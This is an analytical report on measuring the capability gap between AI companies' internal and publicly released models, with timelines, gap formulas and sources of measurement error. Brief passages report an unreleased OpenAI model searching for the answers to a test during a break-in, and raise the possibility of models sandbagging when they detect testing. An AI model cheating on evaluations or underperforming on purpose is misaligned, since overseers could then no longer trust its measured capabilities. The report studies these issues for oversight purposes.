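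More than two dozen people are a lot of sources for a story like this, and some of what they described is visible from outside. A research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, where an OpenAI model searched for the answers to a test it was taking. But "far more powerful" could mean many things. The Riemann proof shows that the research version is extraordinarily good at mathematics when Anthropic gives it enough computing power. The proof doesn't show how the public Claude would have done on the same problem with the same resources, or how much better the research version would be at writing software or planning experiments.

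The table lists the main cases in order of first known internal date. "By" before a date means the model certainly existed by then, though its internal use may have begun much earlier.

| Model | First known internal date | Restricted release | General release | Source | What the dates leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of main training | Outside testers only | March 2023 | miclchen; Delaney and colleagues | How far staff used it for real work |
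| GPT-5 | By 10 July 2025, METR's first access | Outside testers only | 7 August 2025 | miclchen | Use by OpenAI's staff before METR's access |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Summer 2025 | None known | No date known | AI Frontiers | Whether a later product matched it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; Fable 5, a comparable model, on 9 June 2026 | Anthropic; Anthropic | The longer wait for cyber capabilities |
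| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | When staff started using them |
| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None known | None planned in August 2026 | Axios; Mowshowitz | Start date; whether a later product matched it |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 14 August 2026 | Strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers | 3 September 2026 | Axios; Axios | Start date |
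| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 8 September 2026 | None known | No date known | Liberty | Name and start date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | None known | Shelved | Reuters | Whether staff used it for real work |
| Research version of Claude | By 24 November 2026 | None known | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | Mills | Start date; ability outside mathematics |

### Are the waits getting longer?

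Delaney and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that the internal-only period had become shorter since GPT-4, but they compared six months of work inside OpenAI with three weeks of testing by METR. Using outside testers for both models is fairer, and miclchen's timeline makes this possible. OpenAI started recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch. Testers of GPT-4o had roughly two and a half months before its launch in 2024. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025 and got GPT-5 four weeks before release. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. Anthropic's testers often got about a week, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

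The list includes only models with a published duration for outside testing, and miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. Even so, the drop in testing time from months to weeks or days is too large to be an accident of the sample.

This doesn't show that staff have their models for less time, because a company can use a model for months and send it to testers only in the last week. The evaluator Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, but the date when Anthropic's own staff started using it isn't public. That makes it hard to know whether the six weeks between Mythos Preview's internal deployment and its announcement were unusually long for Anthropic or just better documented than usual. Staff may have had a considerable head start on the older models too, since they didn't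 have to wait for a 24-hour review before using them.

The pace of new versions is a more general reason to expect shorter waits before release. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 in under seven months, with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in between. When versions follow each other this quickly, a finished model has less time to stay inside the company before another surpasses it.

However, a tally of completed waits leaves out models that are never released. GPT-4's wait of six or seven months is still the longest with reasonably firm dates at both ends. The waits for Model 2, the olympiad model and the research version of Claude have no end date, so any average would exclude them and underestimate the typical wait. The table has more of these open cases in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. Some of that increase must come from better disclosure, since Anthropic was routinely training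 exploratory versions and had only recently begun to publish reports that mention them.

The dates therefore show that not every new model stays internal for longer than the last. They aren't enough to tell whether the typical wait is getting longer or shorter, because most of the starting dates are secret.

### Is the difference in capability growing?

Mythos Preview is the best example of Patel's point that the size of the gap can grow even when its duration doesn't. It scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as read from the company's chart. At the earlier pace of progress, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after customers got Opus 4.6, so the gap grew by about that much in under three weeks.

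The gap then narrowed as customers got better Opus models during the spring and Fable 5 in June. In July, the difference between Model 2 and the best public model was only about 1.5 points on the same index. The gap jumps when a company starts using a new model and falls when it releases one, so the apparent trend depends on the dates chosen. The gap seems to shrink quickly if measured from February to July, but to grow if measured from June to the Riemann proof. Finding a trend requires comparing the same point in several of these cycles, such as the day before each major release, and the public figures don't cover enough of them.

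The July figure could also understate the gap. It compares Model 2 with Mythos 5, but the public version of Mythos 5 routes some work to an older model. Model 2's lead on CoBench was sizable. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. A test that is too easy for both models will show a small gap even if the real one is large.

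For the autumn, there are only descriptions of the unreleased models, and both the companies and their employees have reasons to make those models sound impressive. Lü argues that Anthropic's disclosure of a stronger model shortly before its stock-market listing helped signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier. Employees who want their company to slow down also have a reason to stress how powerful its models are. Still, the mathematical results are real, and they came from models that customers couldn't use. The gap was probably wider in the autumn than in July, at least in mathematics, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it was wider than in February.

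### Will the best models stay inside?

The interviews by Field and colleagues, published in March 2026, are the main evidence of what researchers expected before most of these cases. Of the 20 participants who gave clear answers, half expected internal use and 20 per cent expected public release. Field and colleagues sorted the answers with the help of Claude, which read each anonymised transcript and could mark an answer as unsure. With only 20 people, misclassifying a few answers would change the percentages noticeably. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that a company would withhold the model from the public and from customers, but not necessarily from government agencies.

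Events since then partly support both sides. The question concerned models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Astra apparently did that for OpenAI, and OpenAI sold it anyway, much as the minority expected. The minority had argued in part that competitors' releases force developers to release too, and the autumn's rapid launches are consistent with that. Model 2 was held back, as the larger group predicted, though this may have cost little revenue if most customers prefer cheaper models. Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4 per cent of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Lü cites. Mowshowitz takes such low adoption as one reason Anthropic might keep an even stronger model to itself.

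Mills reports two developments that could lengthen the wait for general release. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that its spokesperson said could slow releases. Some people also see a solution in keeping the most capable models permanently inside the leading companies, which would sell products for science, mathematics or business that draw on them. Customers would then get some of the benefits but could never use the models freely, because the models would never be generally released.

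## How can the size and duration of the gap be calculated?

To calculate the gap, someone needs two scores for the same date on the same scale. I(t) is the score of the best model that a company's staff use for real work on date t. P(t) is the score of the best model that any ordinary customer can use on that date. The size of the gap is the difference:

G(t) = I(t) − P(t)

Both scores should describe models as people use them. A public model with filters is scored with its filters on, so Claude Fable 5 counts as roughly equal to the older Opus 4.8 in cyberattack skills. A model still in training doesn't count towards I(t) until staff start relying on it.

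The gap's duration can be measured backward or forward in time. The backward lag, B(t), is the time since the company's staff first had a model at least as good as today's best public one. The forward lag, F(t), is the time until the public gets a model at least as good as today's best internal one.

B(t) = t − (the first date on which I reached today's P)

F(t) = (the first date on which P reaches today's I) − t

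Suppose the fictional company Alder has this history over one year:

| Score | Staff start using it | Public gets it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| 154 | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |
| 160 | 1 May | 1 October | 5 months |

On 1 June, staff have the model that scores 160 and customers have the one that scores 150, so the gap is 10 points. Staff first had a 150 model on 1 January, so the backward lag is five months. Customers will get a 160 model on 1 October, so the forward lag is four months, but nobody can know that in June because Alder could cancel a planned release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Alder could report the backward lag on 1 June because it depends only on past records.

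The backward lag grows by a day every day until a better public model comes out, then drops. Alder's lag is almost six months on 30 June and four months on 1 July. A company that reported its lag only on release days would always show it at its lowest, so averaging it over every day of the quarter is fairer.

### Converting months into points

If internal models improve at a steady v points a year, size and backward lag are easy to convert into each other. At the start of the lag, B years ago, the best internal model was as good as today's public one. Internal models have gained v points a year since then, so they are now v × B points ahead:

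G ≈ v × B

The result is approximate because models improve in jumps. Alder's internal score rose by 10 points between 1 January and 1 May, a rate of 30 points a year. At that rate, a five-month lag would produce a gap of 12.5 points, but the actual gap on 1 June was 10.

The forward lag is the time the public needs to reach today's internal level. If the gap is G points and public models gain w points a year, the lag is about G ÷ w years. For example, if the gap is 8 points, internal models gain 24 points a year and public models gain 12, the backward lag is four months and the forward lag is eight. The backward lag therefore understates the public's wait when a company is slowing its releases, which is when a warning would be most useful.

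### The same calculation for open-weight models

Researchers already use this method to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They substitute the best closed model for I and the best open-weight model for P.

The research institute Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its Capabilities Index (ECI) between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag. To measure the gap's size, it subtracted the best open-weight model's score from the best closed model's each day and averaged the differences, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. In October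 2025, Epoch AI had put the average since January 2023 at three months and about 7 points.

A difference of 8 points over four months implies a pace of 24 points a year. Patel warns that the same delay hides a larger difference when progress speeds up. If the pace doubled, for example, a four-month lag would be worth 16 points. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a four-month lag would be worth about 10 to 24 points.

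These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure anyone's internal models. Epoch AI notes that its comparison leaves out leading companies' unreleased models.

The implied 24 points a year is also suspiciously high. Epoch AI estimates the long-run trend at the frontier at 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At that pace, the frontier would gain only 5.5 points in four months. Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for catching up. Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of them. This shortens the lag without changing the difference in points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, and 8 points in six months is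 16 a year, close to the long-run trend. Anyone who publishes an internal-public lag would need to state the rule, since the stricter rule lengthened the lag by half here.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies similar logic to the index from Artificial Analysis. It counts the months from when a closed model first reached a given score to when a record-setting open-weight model matching that score came out. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on this measure because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 when the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60, so the backward lag can be short even when the difference in capability is large. If a company's internal model improved enormously overnight, the backward lag would stay the same that day while the difference in capability jumped, which is a good reason to report both measures.

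The size of the gap can now be calculated for one company, Anthropic, from published scores. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures for its models going back to 2023. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) pointed to an internal model that scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The gap was 6.9 points, about the same as the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

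If a point on Anthropic's scale represents as much progress as a point on Epoch AI's, a gap of 6.9 points equals five months of progress at the long-run pace, or two and a half months at double that pace. The size of the gap is known fairly precisely, but its duration could vary by a factor of two depending on how fast Anthropic is moving. The company could settle the duration by publishing the date when its staff first had a model as good as Fable 5.2.

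### Three baselines

The internal model can be compared with the company's best public model, the best public model from any company, or the best model any rival has, whether public or internal. The last comparison gives the exclusive lead.

Suppose Alder's best internal model scores 170 and its best public model scores 160. Its only serious rival, Birch, has an internal model that scores 169 and a public one that scores 165. Models are improving by 24 points a year.

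| Baseline for Alder | Calculation | Gap | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own public model | 170 − 160 | 10 points | 5 months |
| The best public model from anyone | 170 − 165 | 5 points | 2.5 months |
| The best model held by any rival | 170 − 169 | 1 point | 2 weeks |

It could be true on the same day that Alder's staff have models five months ahead of anything Alder sells, as a journalist might report, and that Alder is only two weeks ahead of its competitor, as the company might reply.

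The same event can also change the three gaps differently. If Birch had to scrap its internal model because of a security problem, Alder's exclusive lead would rise from 1 point to 5, but the other two figures wouldn't change. If Alder started selling access to its 170 model, the gaps with public models would fall to zero. The exclusive lead would still be 1 point, because Alder would control the new model and Birch could only rent it.

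Alder's own public model is the right baseline for judging its release decisions. The best public model from any company is a better baseline for judging whether outsiders can keep up, since outsiders can use any product on the market. The exclusive lead, which helps show whether one company could dominate the others, is the hardest to calculate because it requires secret scores from every serious competitor.

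The natural way to calculate the industry-wide gap is to subtract the best public model's score from the best internal model's score, regardless of which companies built them. This gives 5 points here. Averaging the gaps between each company's own best internal and public models would give 7, because Alder's gap is 10 and Birch's is 4. That average would rise if a weak competitor stopped updating its products, even if the public could still get equally good models from other companies.

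### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale affects the measured size of the gap more than its duration. Stretching the upper half of the scale would change the number of points between two models but not the date when one caught up with the other, because finding that date only requires knowing which model is better. A lag in months is therefore safer to compare across years than a difference in points, provided that the scale ranks models correctly.

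The ECI is the obvious scale for general ability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical approach that also helps examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. The internal and public models therefore don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough benchmarks overlap. Anthropic adapted the method for its own models and added results from internal tests.

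The fit changes as new results arrive, so both scores must come from the same edition of the index. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's autumn 2025 data, but the two models are less than three points apart in its 2026 data. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in the other could create or hide a gap of several points.

The pace v also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the previous two. The conversion from points to months should therefore use the pace during the lag, because an average that includes the slower earlier years would make a recent lag look longer than it was.

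It is also hard to infer from an ECI gap how much more useful work a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. A few extra points could bring a model up to that standard or make no practical difference.

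METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more intuitive unit. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

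Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so the gap should be a ratio. An internal model at four hours and a public one at two are one doubling apart, and so are models at 20 hours and ten, although the second pair differs by ten hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizon for this reason, which turns doublings into equal steps:

G = log₂(internal horizon ÷ public horizon)

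Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so each doubling took slightly more than six months.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models accurately. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about two years of progress at the earlier pace. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even public models were getting harder to measure. The time horizon worked well for comparing models a year or two earlier, but it can't currently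 detect a gap of a few months at the frontier.

Tests in a single domain measure the capabilities that make the gap worrying more directly than a general index does. A general index would largely miss the effect of Fable 5's filters on cyber offence, for example. A company could have a small gap in writing, a moderate one in software and a very large one in mathematics. Averaging these would hide the size of the gap in the domain that matters most, so at least AI research and cyber offence should have separate figures.

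Most domain tests give a percentage score, and equal differences in score needn't represent equal improvements. On CoBench, Anthropic's test of problems from its own research, Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 and left about a quarter fewer problems unsolved. The same rise from 85 per cent would leave five-sixths fewer unsolved. Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids this difficulty, but only if the developer has kept running the same test on its internal and public models, and the test hasn't become too easy for both.

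### Can perplexity measure the gap?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, a scale that doesn't need a list of tasks (Pachocki, 2026). He also published OpenAI's own results. He said the results would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

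A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower values of both are better, so the size of the gap is the public model's loss minus the internal model's loss.

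One advantage of using perplexity to track a gap is that a developer can measure it at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training on a large amount of text, before training the model to be an assistant. Lorica (2026) also points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

However, perplexity doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. In Lorica's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. If o3 had been an internal model and GPT-4o the best public one, the gap in perplexity would have been close to zero. The gap would be exactly zero between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights, no matter how much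 the filters restrict Fable 5.

In Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight models, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. As a rough estimate, a gap measured in perplexity would leave out about half of the progress if closed models behave similarly, but Ivanov isn't sure that they do.

Converting loss into months is risky too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A difference of 0.05 between an internal and a public model would equal more than two years of progress at the old pace but less than four months at the new one. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between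 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He adds that OpenAI admits its text sample was small.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve alongside its ECI scores. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Most of his objections are to limits on perplexity rather than to using it to measure a gap. A bad limit could push developers towards riskier methods, whereas an incomplete measurement can be published beside other measurements.

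Both companies' charts include an unreleased model from November, but subtracting one model's loss from the other's wouldn't measure an exclusive lead, because OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase. Both companies would have to test their models on the same text and adjust for the different ways they split it into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. They also warn that a company could make its figure look worse on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. A company that wanted to hide its internal progress might use a subtler method.

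Perplexity is most useful as an early signal that a much stronger model may be coming. The lag on a general capability index is a better main measure of the gap because it also reflects the later stages of training. Domain tests can cover specific abilities that the index's average hides.

### Counting models that are never released

If a model is still internal and the public has nothing as good, the wait so far is only a minimum for the length of the gap. Leaving out these unfinished waits makes the average too short, because longer waits are more likely to be unfinished.

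Suppose Alder's internal models have reached six new levels of capability. Publicly available models reached three of those levels after two, three and four months. They still haven't reached the other three after one, six and nine months. The finished waits average three months, but two of the unfinished ones have already lasted at least twice that long. Counting the unfinished waits as if they ended today raises the average to about 4.2 months, which is a minimum because those waits are still getting longer.

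Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their solution works here. They count only the cases that have been observed for long enough at each step:

| Months waited | Waits observed that long | Waits ending then | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 80 per cent |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80 × ¾ = 60 per cent |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 60 × ⅔ = 40 per cent |

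The share of models still waiting falls below half at four months, so the median wait is four months. Of the unfinished waits, the one-month wait is too recent to affect the calculation, and the six- and nine-month waits count without a guess about when they will end. The method assumes that unfinished waits are otherwise similar to finished ones. This may be false if a company holds back its most dangerous models, and the true median could then be higher.

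Leaving out unfinished waits can also create a false trend. Suppose half of all models take one month to reach the public and half take nine, and this never changes. Among models that staff started using in the past three months, only the one-month waits can have finished. The average finished wait is one month for these models and five for older ones, so the gap appears to be closing when it hasn't changed. Grouping waits by the date they end avoids this distortion, but a company that stopped releasing models would then disappear from the data.

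If a model never goes on sale, the gap should be measured until the public gets any model that is at least as capable. Fable 5, for example, was at least as capable as Claude Mythos Preview for most purposes.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, identifies three internal models in Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November, all still unreleased in early December. The November model scored clearly higher than Fable 5.2, so the public was still waiting for an equivalent. The August and September models might already have had public equivalents, which would mean their waits were over even though Anthropic had released neither. Finding out would require each model's score and the date when staff began using it.

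## What makes the figures unreliable, and which indirect signs help?

Most errors in comparing internal and public models make the gap look smaller than it is, although a few exaggerate it. A company can also change the reported figure by changing what it tests, sells or publishes, without giving the public anything better to use. Indirect signs from inside the company, such as how much research its AI agents finish unaided and where its computing power goes, can expose some of these problems.

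### Errors in the comparison

Engineers save new snapshots of internal models during training, and staff may switch to a better one before anyone has fully tested it. A score for the last tested snapshot then understates the gap. Slow reporting has the same effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covered events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. If models gain 24 points a year on the ECI, as Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models implies, they gain two points in a month, which is more than Model 2's reported lead over Mythos 5. But a company overstates the gap if it counts a promising snapshot that staff haven't started using.

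When METR studied Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026, it dated models the company never released by the day they became available to most employees, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That rule is clear, but it gives too late a date if a small team has the model first. If a company reserved a model for its executives, the model would never get a date, and the data would leave out the case that worries people most.

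The choice of computing budgets for a test can bias the measured gap in either direction. Suppose the fictional company Alder's internal model scores 170 with the computing power its staff use and 164 with the amount an ordinary customer can afford. Its public model scores 160 on the customer's budget. Testing both models on that budget shows a gap of 4 points, which understates the staff's 10-point advantage in actual use. Running the internal model at full effort and the public one at its default setting would overstate the advantage if customers could also pay for full effort.

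The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power with their models than ordinary users do. This was a rough figure from a social media post, but even a hundredfold difference would matter. Companies also differ in which models they release. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, written when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's strongest model on long tasks, notes that OpenAI readily released models that work on a problem for a long time, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. OpenAI could therefore top the public charts even if the others had equally good models internally.

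Tools and filters also make measurements of the gap unreliable. A test of the bare internal model understates the gap because it leaves out the private code and in-house assistants that staff connect to the model. Testing the public model with its filters off also understates the gap, because customers can't turn them off. Testers would overstate the gap if they gave the internal model a full set of coding tools and the public model none.

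Saturated benchmarks, which are too easy for the models taking them, nearly always make the gap look smaller. On a typical scoring curve, an improvement that lifts an average model from 50 to 73 per cent lifts a very strong one only from 95 to 98. A few errors in the answer key could hide that small difference. A replacement test can exaggerate the gap. If a company builds a harder test out of problems that its public model got wrong, the public model will score low by design, and almost any other model will look better.

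Some models do worse on a test than they would in real work. A model might hold back because it detects that it is being tested, or because its developer trained it to. Testers may also not yet know how to get the best out of a new model, whereas customers have had months to find good ways of using the public one. Both problems usually affect the internal model more, and so understate the gap. If the public model refuses harmless test questions because they resemble dangerous ones, its score drops too, but customers may get the same refusals in practice.

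Companies also choose which results to show, and the direction of that bias depends on the audience. A company that wants to impress investors may publish the test where its unreleased model did best. One that wants to reassure regulators may prefer a test that shows little difference between its internal and public models, or careful wording. Brinsa gives an example of such wording. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

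The public statement would have left a reader with a lower number than the evidence suggested, though it wasn't false. This mattered because Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

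### How a company could shrink the gap on paper

The easiest way to hide the gap is to sell the best model at a price almost nobody will pay. Suppose Alder offers its 170 model to anyone for $50,000 a month. Because any customer may buy it, it counts as a general release and the measured gap falls to zero, even though Alder's staff still use it all day and nearly everyone else still uses the models they had before.

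Measuring the gap at a fixed customer budget would prevent this. If $20 a month buys a model that scores 158 and $200 buys one that scores 162, Alder's gap is 12 points for the first customer and 8 for the second, whatever it charges for the luxury version. The measure also needs to fix the amount of usage, because a programmer can't do much with a subscription that allows only three questions a day to the best model.

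A company could also release the model with its most important skills disabled. If Alder's public version passed every request about AI research to an older model, its score on a general index would hardly change, because few of the index's questions are about AI research. The reported gap would be close to zero, while Alder could still use the model's full abilities for its own research. Claude Fable 5 has a filter of this sort, which Anthropic justifies on safety grounds. The size of the gap can't show whether the reason for a filter is good, but separate scores for AI research and cyber offence, measured with the filters on, would reveal the restriction whatever the reason.

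A company could also manipulate the internal side of the comparison. It could describe the first hundred users of a model as testers, so that internal use officially begins weeks later. It could delay the standard benchmarks until just before release. It could also launch a model the day before a quarterly measurement and withdraw it a week afterwards. Averaging the gap over every day of the quarter makes the last tactic much less useful, and access logs would show what the testers were really doing.

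These tactics are hypothetical, since companies have had little to gain so far from a small official gap. That would change if a rule depended on the figure. Under Patel's proposal, for example, a company would have to release a model for 90 days before using it to build a better one. A company in a hurry would then have a strong incentive to make a token release at an absurdly high price.

### "Public" depends on the country

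A model can be generally available in the US but not in the EU or UK. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often this happens. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

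A figure that uses American release dates therefore understates the gap for some people elsewhere, but the error has usually been small for the best models. The UK never had to wait for a model that ranked highest on the ECI. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Claude 3 Opus held the top rank and Anthropic hadn't yet opened its web app there. European developers could use the model from the first day through the API, the service that lets programs send requests to a model, so the delay mainly affected people without programming skills.

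GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Image, audio and video features seem to have faced higher barriers than text, so an index of text benchmarks would miss part of the difference between countries. The attributions rely on public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that a product wasn't ready.

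The delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies released all their public models in the EU and UK without delay. Restricted releases, including those of Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, had become more important by then. GovAI cites the export controls on Anthropic's models and suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than their own regulators.

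The study covers four American companies and two wealthy markets, so it can't show how long people in Nigeria or Indonesia wait for access. Anyone who publishes a figure for the gap should at least name the country and say whether "public" means an app, the API or both. To know how far behind its officials and companies are, a government needs a figure for its own country.

### What to look for inside a company

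Because the direct figures are so easy to get wrong, it helps to know how the best models are changing the company that has them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how much of AI research is automated, how that affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

Research evaluations come closest of these metrics to measuring the gap. They test a model on AI research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, and can show that it is able to take over some work even before the company has reorganised around it. If a company ran the same evaluation on its internal and public models, it would measure the gap in the field where a lead is most likely to be self-reinforcing. Chan and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. A model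 could therefore be far better at coming up with ideas without scoring much higher.

Randomised trials, in which some people work with AI and others without it, should give better evidence of real productivity. But they take much more effort, and METR (2026) reported in February that its own trials of software developers had become unreliable. These trials require people to give up AI for part of their work. Those who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse, and if they do, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

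Records of how staff spend their time show how the work is changing. If researchers used to spend most of the week writing code and now spend it checking AI-written code, automation has advanced, whatever the benchmarks show. These records are more trustworthy than staff estimates of how much faster they work. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. Its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

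Chan and colleagues consider three other metrics relatively straightforward for companies to collect:

- **Distribution of computing power.** This is the division of a company's chips between uses such as training, experiments and serving customers. A shift towards internal research would fit the worry that a company is keeping more of its capability for itself, but it could also mean that a large training run has begun.
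- **Headcount.** If research output keeps rising while the number of researchers falls, AI is probably doing more of the work, and fewer people are in a position to notice misconduct. A company could also cut its headcount by using contractors.
- **Capital share.** This is the part of research spending that goes on capital, mainly computing, rather than on people. A company that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on researchers has a capital share of 60 per cent. If computing rises to $1.4 billion and pay doesn't change, the share is 78 per cent. More expensive chips would raise it too.

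Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources, so these two metrics are useful when a company won't cooperate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers some of the same topics, with measures of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company allocates computing power.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reached similar conclusions after a July 2025 workshop with staff from AI companies, officials and academics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the indicators into measures of general capability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. The workshop produced some examples of possible internal signs. One employee was using internal AI tools to generate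 about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. A successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

Such stories show what is possible when things go well, and the people who tell them chose the tasks. Toner and colleagues also doubt that better data would settle the larger dispute. If automated coding rises sharply, someone who expects research to hit a bottleneck can conclude that the bottleneck is still ahead, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion will conclude that it has begun. Toner and colleagues still want companies to collect the data, partly because a large acceleration could otherwise happen in secret and leave outsiders further behind.

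### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

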